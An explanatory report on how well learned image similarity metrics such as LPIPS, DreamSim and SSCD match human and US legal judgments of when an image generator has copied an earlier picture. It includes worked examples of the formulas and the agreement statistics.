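# Do learned image similarity metrics agree with people about copying?

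## How copying by image generators is judged

An image generator is a program that makes pictures from written prompts. Its developer trains it on a large collection of existing pictures and captions, and occasionally one of its outputs looks a lot like a picture somebody made earlier. Suppose a user types "lighthouse in a storm" and gets a white tower on a black rock with a wave breaking on the left, and a photographer published a picture matching that description in 2015. Either a person can look at both pictures and judge whether the generator copied the photograph, or a program can compare them and return a similarity score. If someone has already decided that any score above 0.75 counts as a copy, a score of 0.83 does.

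In court, people judge whether one image copies another. Researchers and developers mostly use similarity scores instead, because nobody can check millions of outputs by eye against a training collection that may contain billions of pictures. These scores are useful only to the extent that they match human judgment.

### Kinds of copying

Copying means taking recognisable material from a particular earlier image, not merely resembling it. The most obvious kind is near-exact reproduction. For example, a generated image of a lighthouse might match an existing photograph down to the individual waves, except for some blur or a slightly different crop. If the photograph was in the training data, this is called memorisation, which also includes reproducing only part of a training image.

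In partial copying, the generated image takes the tower and the rock from the photograph, and everything else is new. A viewer who knows the photograph may recognise the tower at once, even though most of the frame is original.

Copying is harder to judge when a generator shows a known character in a new pose. A generator can draw a film character riding a bicycle, which the character never did in any film. No earlier frame closely matches the output, but people can still easily recognise the character. Film studios object to such images in their suit against the image company Midjourney. The law professor Tushnet (2026) writes in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the studios object both to the copying of their characters in training and to the distribution of those characters to subscribers in images and videos.

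Image generators can also imitate an artist's style, applying the artist's palette, brushwork or lighting to a subject the artist never painted. People disagree about whether this is a wrong. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, a survey of technical protections by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists style mimicry as an infringement risk, along with near-duplicates. By contrast, in October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing partly that the outputs copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). Under the definition above, a shared style is only resemblance unless the output also contains recognisable material from a particular picture, which makes it copying.

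### Why resemblance is not enough

Two photographers who shoot the same headland in the same weather may take nearly the same picture without either copying the other. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026), a mathematical treatment of copyright protection for generators, notes that US law allows people to create substantially similar works independently. A plaintiff must therefore prove access as well as similarity, meaning that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the original. Bloomberg Law's *Disney Defeats Writer's Bid for a 'Moana' Copyright Trial Redo* (2025) reports that a writer who sued Disney over the film *Moana* lost because the jury found that Disney never had access to his script, and that the judge refused a new trial.

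Similarity can have further innocent explanations when the image comes from a generator. The output and the photograph may share an older source, such as a famous painting. The user may also have put the material into the prompt. In Cohen's example, the user instructs the model to print whatever text follows, so the copying is plainly the user's doing. A high score on a pair of images is compatible with all of these explanations, so its weight as evidence of copying depends on what else is known, above all whether the earlier picture was in the training data.

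### The US legal test

*Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) lays out the order in which American courts take the questions. The plaintiff must own a valid copyright and then show that the defendant copied in fact. The evidence of copying can be direct or indirect, and indirect evidence means access plus enough similarity to make copying the most logical inference. Strong evidence of one can offset weak evidence of the other, so if the works are strikingly similar, a court may infer access from the similarity itself. In 2025 a federal appeals court tightened what plaintiffs who rely on access must plead about it in an age of social media algorithms, according to *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), a review by the law firm Debevoise.

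Proving copying in fact does not by itself prove infringement. Anyone may take a trivial amount of a work or elements already in the public domain, and copyright protects expression but not ideas. Cohen gives the example of a cookbook, whose text and pictures may be protected while the method of cooking a dish is not. Similarly, nobody owns the idea of a lighthouse in a storm, though a photographer may have a claim to a particular framing and light. A defendant infringes only by taking enough protected expression to make the works substantially similar, as judged by an "ordinary observer", a lay person who compares the two.

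The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York, established a two-part test in 1946 in *Arnstein v. Porter*, a songwriter's suit against Cole Porter. Experts may dissect the works to help decide whether the defendant copied. Ordinary listeners' response then decides whether the copying was unlawful, without expert evidence or dissection. When a work mixes protectable and unprotectable elements, courts there use a "more discerning observer", who has to set the unprotectable ones aside. Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* describes a recent use of that version.

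The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, divides the comparison differently. Its extrinsic test compares the works objectively by analyzing their parts, with help from experts. The intrinsic test is based on how an ordinary reasonable person responds to the two works, and experts play no role in it. A plaintiff must pass both tests, as Fenwick's *Ink-Signed & Sealed* explains.

Neither court gives jurors much help with the comparison itself, and Balganesh and colleagues found that the tests in every circuit offer "surprisingly little direction". Courts tell jurors to compare the works as wholes, by their "total concept and feel", and to weigh both how much the defendant took and how important it was to the original. Some courts want the reaction to be "spontaneous and immediate". The same researchers found by experiment that people's answers can also change depending on what they know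 about how the works were created.

Copying in fact does not always amount to infringement. Kat Von D, a celebrity tattoo artist, admitted that she based a tattoo of Miles Davis on a 1989 photograph by Jeffrey Sedlik. A jury still found no infringement, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the verdict in January 2026, according to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict* (2026). The standard people apply is also unsettled, at least in California. Two concurring opinions questioned the extrinsic and intrinsic tests and invited the full court to reconsider them, and Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026) still listed the dispute as one that could produce a significant ruling.

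Shared genre causes the opposite difficulty by producing much similarity that does not count as copying. In a 2026 case over fantasy novels, the court assumed that the defendants had access to the plaintiff's manuscripts (Loeb & Loeb, *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney*, 2026). It still ruled against the plaintiff, finding the books alike only in the ways that all young adult "romantasy" novels are alike (judgment reproduced by Docket Alarm, 2026).

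A US court has applied the same test to a case about AI images. In June 2025 Robert Santora, a freelance artist, sued the publisher Hachette, alleging that it had used AI to make new covers for Sandra Brown's thrillers out of covers he had designed. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI*, his complaint pointed to the author's name in large sans-serif type and to a cleaner, more unified "look and feel". The commentary anticipated a problem with this argument, since a big font and a sleek design are not protectable in themselves, although a particular combination of layout, colour and type can be. In July 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed the claims before they reached a jury because Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. The alleged use of AI did not save the claims, although Law360's headline, *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP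 Claims Tossed, For Now*, describes the dismissal as "for now". Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to ‘substantial similarity’ test*, reports that other US judges have also continued to require a plausible showing of substantial similarity before claims over AI outputs can go ahead.

Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios sued Midjourney. In October 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and a motion on one of the claims was undecided, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

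### The automated judge, step by step

The program that replaces the observer first turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that a neural network computes from the image. Developers train the network to give similar lists to images that are alike in a chosen respect. For a perceptual metric, such as LPIPS or DreamSim, they fit the network's comparisons to human judgements of which images look alike. For a copy-detection descriptor, such as SSCD, they train the network to match an image with edited copies of itself, for instance cropped or recoloured versions.

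Next comes the score. A common choice is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the score is 0. Some metrics return a distance instead, so a lower number means the images are more alike.

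There is seldom a single suspect photograph to compare with, so the program scores the generated image against every picture in a collection, ideally the whole training set, and keeps the closest match. Larger collections produce more false matches. If an unrelated pair clears the threshold once in ten million comparisons, a search through a million unrelated pictures turns up a false match for nearly one generated image in ten (treating the comparisons as independent). The search also requires access to the collection, which outsiders usually lack. In the Midjourney case, an order of September 29, 2026 covers roughly the material such a search needs. It requires the company to copy the image and video data behind several generations of its models, including any embeddings it kept, into storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control.

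The program then applies a threshold, the score above which a pair counts as a copy. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem, and the law does not specify a number. Naraghi reports in *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims* that the court declined to adopt rigid quantitative thresholds in a suit over text that news publishers brought against the AI company Cohere.

The result is either a judgment about whether one image is a copy or a copying rate for a set of images. If 12 of 1,000 generated images have a closest match with similarity above the threshold, the reported copying rate is 1.2%.

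Cohen writes SubSim(w) for the set of all works substantially similar to a work w, and deliberately leaves its contents to the law or to the opinion of a typical judge or jury rather than computing them. A metric with a threshold can be used to compute a set of all images that score above the threshold against w, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that this set matches SubSim(w).

Three groups depend on the procedure. Researchers who study memorisation use it to estimate how often a generator reproduces its training images. Those who propose a mitigation, a change to a generator or its prompts meant to reduce copying, use it to show that the rate fell. Shi and colleagues review many mitigations, from filtering the training data to steering the model during generation, and identify the lack of standardised evaluation as a gap in the field. Developers can use the procedure as an output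 filter, which blocks an image before the user sees it. The lawsuits also create pressure for some form of control. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the studios argue in their complaint that Midjourney could exclude copyrighted works from its training data and control its subscribers' prompts.

In each of these uses, the score determines whether an output counts as harmful, and usually no person checks. This makes the metric a safety judge, like a classifier that screens chatbot replies for dangerous instructions, and its mistakes have similar consequences. A filter that misses copies lets them through, and a mitigation may appear to work when it has only shifted the copying into a form the metric does not detect well.

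### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers who check a metric against human judgement use several measures, and a metric can do well on one and badly on another.

In a two-alternative choice, a person sees a reference image and two candidates and picks the candidate more like the reference. The candidate with the higher similarity score counts as the metric's choice. If this matches the person's choice in 8 trials out of 10, the metric's agreement is 80%, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. These trials test only which candidate is closer to the reference, so both candidates may be copies, or neither.

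Pearson correlation suits graded labels. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If people rate five pairs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale where 5 means total replication, and a metric scores the same pairs 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the correlation is 0.8. Adding 0.5 to every score leaves the correlation at 0.8, but a threshold of 0.45 then flags all five pairs instead of one. A good correlation therefore does not show that a given threshold is in the right place.

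For yes-or-no verdicts everything follows from four counts. Take 100 pairs, of which people call 20 copies:

| | People: copy | People: not a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Metric: copy | 15 | 10 |
| Metric: not a copy | 5 | 70 |

The 10 pairs that the metric flags as copies but people do not are false positives, 12.5% of the 80 innocent pairs. The 5 copies it misses are false negatives, 25% of the 20 real copies. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the metric matches people's judgments, here 85%. That is only five percentage points higher than the accuracy of a program that never flags anything.

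F1 leaves out the 70 pairs that people and the program agree are not copies. It is the harmonic mean of precision (15 of the 25 flagged pairs are copies, or 0.60) and recall (15 of the 20 copies are flagged, or 0.75), which comes to 0.67, compared with 0 for the program that never flags anything.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. People label 20% of pairs as copies and the metric labels 25%, so if their labels were independent, they would agree on 5% of pairs as copies and 60% as non-copies, or 65% in total. Kappa divides the observed agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it: (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. The program that never flags anything again scores 0.

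All of these measures except the two error rates depend on how common copies are in the test, and a balanced test set has a much higher share of copies than the images a filter checks. If only 100 images in 10,000 were copies and the error rates stayed the same, the metric would catch 75 of them and raise about 1,240 false alarms, so only around 6% of the images it flagged would be copies.

Each of these figures needs to be compared with the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with one another. A kappa of 0.57 is close to human performance if two people reach 0.60 on the same pairs, but poor if they reach 0.90. Despite the name, a metric can exceed this ceiling. If people split 7 to 3 on a choice between two options, two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a metric that sides with the majority agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

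## Perceptual metrics and the human choices they are fitted to

How much a perceptual metric reveals about copying depends on which pictures its human judges saw and what question they answered. Both are documented for LPIPS and DreamSim.

### Asking people how alike two images are

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on the physical stimulus. Psychophysicists often use the two-alternative choice described above. The person has to pick one of the two candidates, even if both seem equally close to the reference or neither looks anything like it.

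A just-noticeable-difference experiment looks for the point at which a change becomes visible. People say whether two images are identical, a question that has a correct answer, unlike a choice between two candidates. In such an experiment for *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) showed viewers four images in a row, each for half a second, with one-second gaps. The first and third images formed one pair and the second and fourth another, and viewers then said whether each pair was identical. This order kept them from comparing two images side by side, so they had to rely on a first impression. Viewers called 20.4% of the altered pairs identical.

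People can also rate similarity on a scale, and researchers then average the ratings into a mean opinion score. *FoMo* (Lew, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains why many researchers have moved away from this method. Averaging out the noise takes many raters. KADID-10k, a large dataset, needed more than 2,200 people to provide 30 ratings for each of its 10,125 distorted images, which were made from just 81 pictures. People also use scales differently, and the same distorted image can get quite different scores in two datasets.

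Most recent perceptual metrics are trained on forced choices because these are easier to collect and more consistent. However, a forced choice only ranks two candidates against one reference image. Calling every pair that scores above 0.75 a copy requires a scale that means the same thing for all images, which forced choices do not directly provide.

### Asymmetry and context

A mathematical distance obeys three rules. No object is closer to another than to itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that human similarity judgements break the second rule and fit the other two poorly. For example, people say that a portrait resembles the person, but seldom that the person resembles the portrait.

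Tversky tested whether the order of a comparison affects judged similarity, using 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Two more groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, one group for each order. The average rating was higher when the less prominent country was the subject of the comparison.

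Pairs of geometric figures gave the same result, as did letters shown for about a millisecond. When one letter contained the other, as E contains F, people wrongly called them the same in 17.1% of trials if the fuller letter was the standard and in 12.4% if the simpler one was.

To explain this, Tversky treated each object as a set of features:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features of objects a and b, and f measures how much a set of features stands out. The first term covers the features the objects share, the second those only a has, and the third those only b has. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task. When people judge how similar a is to b, they concentrate on a, so α is larger than β.

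Suppose the lighthouse photograph has four equally noticeable features: a tower, a rock, a wave and a sky. A generator puts the same tower and rock into a harbour scene with eight other features. With θ = 2, α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the similarity of the photograph to the harbour scene is 4 − 0.8 − 0.8, or 2.4. The similarity of the harbour scene to the photograph is 4 − 3.2 − 0.2, or 0.6. LPIPS, DreamSim and cosine similarity each give the same value whichever image comes first.

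In partial copying, an output may contain half of a photograph while that half makes up a small part of the output. A symmetric score is the same when the two images are compared in either order, so it cannot show whether the leftover material belongs to the original or to the new image, even if a program records which image is the original.

Some of the metrics that Lew and colleagues trained gave slightly different distances when the two images were swapped, so the researchers averaged the two values to make the distance symmetric. This is reasonable engineering, but human similarity judgements are sometimes asymmetric, and an averaged metric cannot reproduce that.

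Tversky also found that similarity and difference are not always opposites. In one comparison, 67% of one group said West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70% of another group said the two Germanys were more different. People knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more differences. A generated image that reproduces a character exactly but changes everything else could plausibly get the same mixed response, which no single distance can represent.

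The asymmetries are modest, and Tversky chose pairs that would show them. He accepted that symmetry holds in many situations and is a useful approximation in many others.

Tversky's evidence that similarity depends on context has held up less well. In one experiment, people chose which of three drawn faces was most like a neutral face. When the choices were one frowning face and two smiling ones, 44% picked the frowning face. The share fell to 12% when a second frowning face replaced one of the smiling ones. Tversky concluded that the second frowning face had changed which features people found important.

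A simpler explanation is what psychologists call substitution. A second frowning face may just split the votes of people who already thought frowning was closer to neutral. Asking people to rank all the faces avoids this problem. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments on faces and countries with larger samples and plans registered in advance, and found an average effect of 4.75 percentage points. When they used rankings to eliminate substitution, they found no sign of a remaining effect in the combined data, although one of the four samples still showed it. Asymmetry is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed distance than context is.

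### LPIPS

Richard Zhang and four colleagues introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) in 2018, along with BAPPS, the dataset of human judgements it was fitted to. BAPPS contains image patches of 64 by 64 pixels, with distortions that include blur, noise and the artifacts neural networks introduce when they process images. According to Fu and colleagues, the dataset has about 187,700 two-alternative choices with an average of 2.6 judges each, and 9,600 just-noticeable-difference pairs with three judges each.

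LPIPS starts with a network that already recognises objects, such as AlexNet. The network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position, and each number comes from a channel that responds to a particular visual pattern. The distance between images x and y is:

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ Σₖ wₗₖ (x̂ₗₚₖ − ŷₗₚₖ)²

The indices l, p and k stand for layer, position and channel. The hats mean that LPIPS first scales the list of channel values at each position to length 1. It then subtracts one image's values from the other's, squares the differences, multiplies each square by a channel weight w and adds up the results. Finally, it averages these sums over the Nₗ positions in each layer and adds the averages across layers.

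For example, a layer might have two positions and two channels, with channel weights of 0.5 and 2. At the first position, the values are (3, 4) for one image and (0, 5) for the other. Scaling them to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), so the squared differences are 0.36 and 0.04. The weighted sum is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. If the images match at the second position, the distance is the average over the two positions, 0.13.

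Swapping the two weights would raise the distance to 0.37 without changing the images. During training, the developers keep the underlying network fixed and adjust these weights so that the patch that people chose tends to get the smaller distance.

LPIPS compares the same position in both images. That works well for a blurred patch, but if a generator moves a copied tower to the other side of the frame, LPIPS mostly compares the tower with sky.

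In its developers' tests on BAPPS, LPIPS agreed with human judges about 70% of the time. Measures that compare pixels more directly reached about 63%, and people agreed with one another about 74% of the time. LPIPS therefore closed more than half of the gap between pixel measures and people. Human agreement is low because judges often disagree when two damaged patches are about equally far from the original.

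### DreamSim

Small patches show texture and colour but hardly any composition. Fu and colleagues wanted a metric that also responds to things like pose, layout and the number of objects, so they collected a dataset called NIGHTS. They made the images with the image generator Stable Diffusion, using prompts that began "An image of a" and ended with a category, such as a type of flower or food. They started with 100,000 triplets, each containing a reference image and two candidates generated from the same prompt.

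Online workers then chose the closer candidate in each triplet. Some trials were checks in which one candidate was the reference itself and the other came from a completely different prompt. The researchers discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who failed at least one check. They held ten rounds of voting and dropped a triplet as soon as two valid votes disagreed. The second round removed 18,904 triplets. At the end, 20,019 remained, each with at least six votes, all for the same candidate.

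This filter is strict. If 90% of people would choose the same candidate, seven judges in a row agree about 48% of the time. If 70% would, they agree only about 8% of the time, and if people are evenly divided, they agree less than 2% of the time. Most of the triplets that remain are probably easy for almost everyone.

DreamSim combines three existing embeddings. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, OpenCLIP is an open-source version of it, and DINO learned from images without captions or labels. DreamSim joins their three lists of numbers end to end and uses one minus the cosine similarity as the distance. The developers then tuned less than 1% of the networks' parameters to fit the human choices, using this loss:

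L = max(0, 0.05 − ȳ(d₀ − d₁))

The distances from the reference to the two candidates are d₀ and d₁, and ȳ is 1 if people chose candidate 1 and −1 if they chose candidate 0. Suppose they chose candidate 1. If d₀ is 0.40 and d₁ is 0.30, the loss is zero, because the chosen image is closer by more than the margin of 0.05. Distances of 0.32 and 0.30 are in the right order but differ by less than the margin, so the loss is 0.03. Distances of 0.30 and 0.40 are in the wrong order, and the loss is 0.15. Training changes the parameters to reduce the total loss.

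Fu and colleagues tested DreamSim and other metrics on 2,120 triplets that they had kept out of training:

| Metric | What it compares | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Individual pixels | 57.1% |
| SSIM | Small windows of pixels | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | Network features, with weights fitted to BAPPS | 70.7% |
| CLIP | Embeddings | 83.1% |
| DINO | Embeddings | 90.1% |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | Embeddings, before tuning | 90.8% |
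| DreamSim | The combined embeddings, after tuning on NIGHTS | 96.2% |

Random guessing would get 50%. LPIPS scores about 70% on both NIGHTS and BAPPS. That is close to the human ceiling on BAPPS but well short of it on NIGHTS, where the ceiling is 100% because the researchers removed every triplet on which valid votes differed. DreamSim's 96.2% on NIGHTS therefore does not show that it predicts people's choices in general better than LPIPS does on BAPPS.

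DINO scores almost 20 points higher than LPIPS, although only LPIPS was fitted to human similarity judgements. Those judgements were about blur and noise in tiny patches. Fitting a metric to human judgements helps mainly with the kind of comparison people made when giving them.

Other results support the idea that a metric's agreement with people depends on the human choices it was trained on. Tuning on NIGHTS brought most of the embeddings closer to people's judgments on BAPPS. It moved them further away on THINGS, a dataset in which people pick the odd one out of three objects, mostly by what the objects are. Lew and colleagues trained DreamSim's architecture on different datasets and tested it on PIPAL, a collection of restored images that people had compared for quality. The rank correlation with people was 0.760 after training on BAPPS and 0.662 after training on NIGHTS.

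### What the scores imply about copying

DreamSim's result is arguably good news for copy detection. Some courts want jurors to react spontaneously, and Fu and colleagues deliberately collected judgements that are instinctive and widely shared. A metric that reproduces those judgements might look like a fair substitute for the ordinary observer.

The judges were told, "Select whether Image A or B is more similar to the Reference." They were not asked whether either image was a copy, and the answer would usually have been the same for both. Both candidates in BAPPS are damaged versions of the reference and contain its material, so they are mostly copies. In NIGHTS, all three images come from one prompt, and the candidates are mostly not copies but resemble the reference because they share its category and generator.

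A copy detector has to separate copies from lookalikes. Suppose one image takes the exact tower from the lighthouse photograph but puts it in a sunny harbour, and another shows a different lighthouse in the same storm, with the same composition and colours. Many people would probably say the second image is more similar to the photograph but the first one copies it. A metric that perfectly predicted their similarity judgments would therefore rank the two images in the wrong order for copying.

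Filtering for unanimity was also most likely to remove triplets on which reasonable people could disagree, and the pairs that lead to disputes are often of that kind. DreamSim's 96.2% is therefore little evidence of how it handles borderline cases. A metric could do very well on NIGHTS and still perform close to chance on the triplets the filter removed.

NIGHTS also has few of the subjects that come up in complaints about image generators. Fu and colleagues left out categories such as "man" and "baby" because the generator often drew them badly, and human faces appear in less than 0.5% of the dataset. DreamSim responds to the presence of people, but the human choices are barely a test of whether it can identify the same person or character in two pictures.

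Another of their experiments is closer to what a copy detector does. For each query picture, five metrics were used to search a collection of about 30,000 images, and people chose the result most similar to the query. DreamSim's result won most often, with 36.8% of choices on a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, and 33.6% on ordinary photographs. If people had no preference, each metric would have received 20%. So DreamSim's advantage carries over to images outside its training data, but in about two-thirds of cases people preferred another metric's result.

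Perceptual metrics can still be useful for judging copying. A nearly exact reproduction is both a copy and very similar to its source, so any of the better metrics should rate it as closer to the source than an unrelated picture. It is unclear how well the metrics handle cases between those extremes, and only tests on image pairs labelled for copying can settle that. Researchers have run such tests on LPIPS and other metrics, and the results appear later in this report.

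### Variants of one image and unrelated pairs

In two papers from 2026, people ranked several images instead of choosing between two. To produce training data without human judges, Lew and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step and settles the layout before the details. They added noise to a reference image and had the model finish the picture again. A little noise changes only fine details, while a lot leaves hardly anything except the coarse structure. The amount of noise then serves as a label for how far the new image is from the reference.

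As a check on the label, 30 participants ranked five such variants from most to least similar to a reference, giving 1,982 responses across 190 photographs. The Spearman correlation between their rankings and the noise levels was 0.970. This measure equals 1 when two orderings are identical and, for a list of five, 0.9 when two neighbours are swapped. The correlation between different raters was 0.960, so the label agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

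This is strong evidence for the label, but the task was easy. All five variants start from the same picture, and each increase in noise removes more of it. They fall roughly on a single scale from nearly identical to loosely related, and people only have to judge where each one belongs on it.

A metric can also get every comparison of this kind right and still work badly with a threshold. Suppose it gives two variants of a lighthouse picture distances of 0.10 and 0.20, and two variants of a portrait distances of 0.40 and 0.60. If people agree with the order in each case, the metric scores 100%. But a threshold of 0.30 would flag both lighthouses and neither portrait, even if people thought the closer portrait was an obvious copy and the more distant lighthouse was not. LPIPS and DreamSim are trained only by comparing distances to the same reference, so their training does not rule this out.

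Lew and colleagues tested whether their label has this problem. They showed 28 people two pairs of images at a time, each with a different reference and one of its variants, and asked which pair was more alike. The 5,713 responses agreed with the label 90.2% of the time. Agreement was above 99% when the noise levels were far apart, but only 64.3% when they were within ten steps of each other on a scale of 50. People also found those cases difficult, and two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer about 75% of the time.

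The researchers then ranked 20,000 pairs by their distances under existing metrics. The rankings correlated with the label at 0.932 for one version of LPIPS and 0.904 for DreamSim. For variants like these, distances from both metrics seem fairly comparable across pictures, and the lighthouse and portrait example is more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. Still, every pair consisted of an image and a reworked version of it, so the participants never compared images with separate origins, and the researchers didn't ask them at what noise level a variant stopped being a copy.

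Metrics do much worse when the images vary more freely. *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that standard metrics agree only moderately with the rankings people give when they try to recreate a picture. Each of the 20 participants tried to reproduce ten target images with a generator, writing ten successive prompts for each target. They then ranked the ten results by similarity to the target. The Spearman correlation between these rankings and LPIPS was 0.432.

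Trinh and colleagues refitted the weights that LPIPS uses to combine its layers, using the participants' rankings. The new version, CLPIPS, reached 0.524. They describe it as personalised, although they trained a single model on everybody's rankings. They note that they have not directly tested whether the new weights work on unseen images.

It is hard to know how bad 0.432 is. People ranked images that they had generated themselves, so each set has only one ranking, and there is no measure of agreement between people to compare the metric with. The result is also not directly comparable with the 0.970 from *FoMo*, which measures how well people agree with a noise level rather than with a metric. Ten images are also harder to rank than five, especially if several are about equally good.

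But the images probably explain much of the difference. One attempt at a lighthouse might have the right tower and the wrong sky, while the next has the right colours but shows the tower from another side. Neither is a more damaged version of the other. To rank them, a person has to decide how much the tower matters compared with the colours. People may decide this differently, while LPIPS applies the same weights for everyone.

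Pairs with no image in common are even harder to compare. Suppose one output keeps the tower from a photograph and changes everything around it, while another keeps the pose and lighting of a portrait but shows a different person. Someone deciding which output is closer to its source has no shared reference, and a copied tower is hard to weigh against a copied pose. BAPPS, NIGHTS and the two studies from 2026 contain no comparisons of this kind. A copy filter makes them implicitly because it applies one threshold to every pair.

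## Copy-detection scores and where the threshold is set

A copy filter needs a given score to mean the same thing for a lighthouse, a portrait and a car tyre, but the training of LPIPS and DreamSim does not ensure this. Content moderators have a similar need, because once they have ruled on a picture, the platform wants to recognise every later upload of it, including screenshots and edited versions. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD for this purpose. Researchers soon used it to look for copying by image generators, often with a threshold of 0.5.

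### How SSCD works

Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same original picture. Two photographs of the same lighthouse taken a second apart are not copies, however similar they look. Under this definition nobody has to label anything, because a program can make any number of copies by editing pictures.

Training uses 4,096 pictures at a time. The program makes two randomly edited versions of each, and a neural network turns every version into a list of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. For an image i and its partner j, the other version of the same picture, the loss is:

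ℓᵢⱼ = −log( exp(sᵢⱼ / 0.05) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / 0.05) )

Here s is the cosine similarity between two images, and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, including the partner. The loss falls when the partner becomes more similar to the image or the rest of the batch becomes less similar to it, so training pulls versions of the same picture together and pushes different pictures apart.

Like DreamSim's loss, this loss depends only on differences between scores, so it does not give a score of 0.5 a fixed meaning. For example, if the batch contains only one image besides the pair, the loss is 0.31 when the partner scores 0.50 and the other image 0.45, and also when they score 0.90 and 0.85. Widening the gap from 0.05 to 0.20 cuts the loss to 0.02.

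Partly for this reason, Pizzi and colleagues added an entropy term:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( minⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ )

For each of the N embeddings zᵢ, the program finds the nearest embedding zⱼ that comes from a different picture and takes the negative logarithm of the distance. A neighbour at distance 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.7, and one at 1 adds nothing. Training tries to reduce this sum, which spreads the embeddings more evenly. Otherwise, pictures of a common subject might all lie close together and score highly with one another, while a picture of a rare subject would lie far from its neighbours.

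The researchers tested SSCD on DISC2021, a dataset with a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are edited copies of a reference. Their measure summarises precision and recall when a single threshold applies to every query. Adding the entropy term raised the result from 33.0 to 50.4 out of 100. Training on more varied edits and on pictures like those in the test raised it further, to 61.5. The entropy term thus makes scores more comparable across pictures, but using a single threshold still causes many errors.

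The documentation for the code for *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection (SSCD)* gives one calibrated figure, for the model the developers recommend as a default: 90% of DISC2021 pairs that score above 0.75 are copies. This precision depends on how common copies are. One in five DISC2021 queries has a source to find, so the figure doesn't apply to a generator that copies once in a thousand images.

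### Edited pictures and redrawn ones

The edits applied to pictures during training determine which changes SSCD learns to ignore. They include crops, horizontal flips, blur, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. The fuller versions of SSCD add rotation, JPEG compression, and overlaid text or emoji. In a few per cent of cases, two pictures are also blended, or a rectangle from one is pasted into the other, so the training data includes some partial copies.

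Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD is imprecise on images that contain only text and may match different photographs of the same landmark. It also has trouble with collages where the copied material takes up only a small area. Pizzi and colleagues expected platforms to use the score to shortlist candidates, then verify them by a second method.

Training edits such as crops, flips and blurs all start from the pixels of the original, while a generator draws a new picture. It may reproduce the tower from the lighthouse photograph with one window missing, a slightly different outline and entirely new waves. None of the training edits produces changes like these, so the network was never trained on an example showing whether a redrawn tower should count as a copy.

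SSCD may still give a redrawn picture a high score, because the picture often keeps the layout and large shapes of its source, which also survive a heavy blur. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), a study of statistical tests for memorisation, compared several measures and found that only SSCD similarity detected Stable Diffusion's reproduction of layouts. A later section covers how well the scores match human labels on generated images.

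### Where 0.5 came from

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared SSCD with nine other ways of finding copied content, using ten datasets. Five consisted of real photographs, and the task was to find other pictures of the same building, object or species of bird. The researchers made the other five by putting part of one image into another, for example by pasting in a square patch, or by keeping half of a picture and having a diffusion model fill in the rest.

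SSCD did best on the synthetic datasets. Its mean average precision was 99.9 out of 100 on the dataset of half-kept pictures and 2.0 on the birds, its lowest score on the ten datasets. Mean average precision measures how close to the top of the ranking the right matches appear. This pattern is expected of a network trained to keep different pictures of the same kind of thing apart. Two other networks, one of them a version of DINO, ranked very slightly higher on average over all ten datasets.

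These results are good evidence that SSCD can find reused pixels. They are weaker evidence that it can detect copying by image generators, because the copied part of each synthetic image came directly from its source, with at most some blurring, recolouring or resizing. They also don't show where to set a threshold, since mean average precision depends only on the order of the matches.

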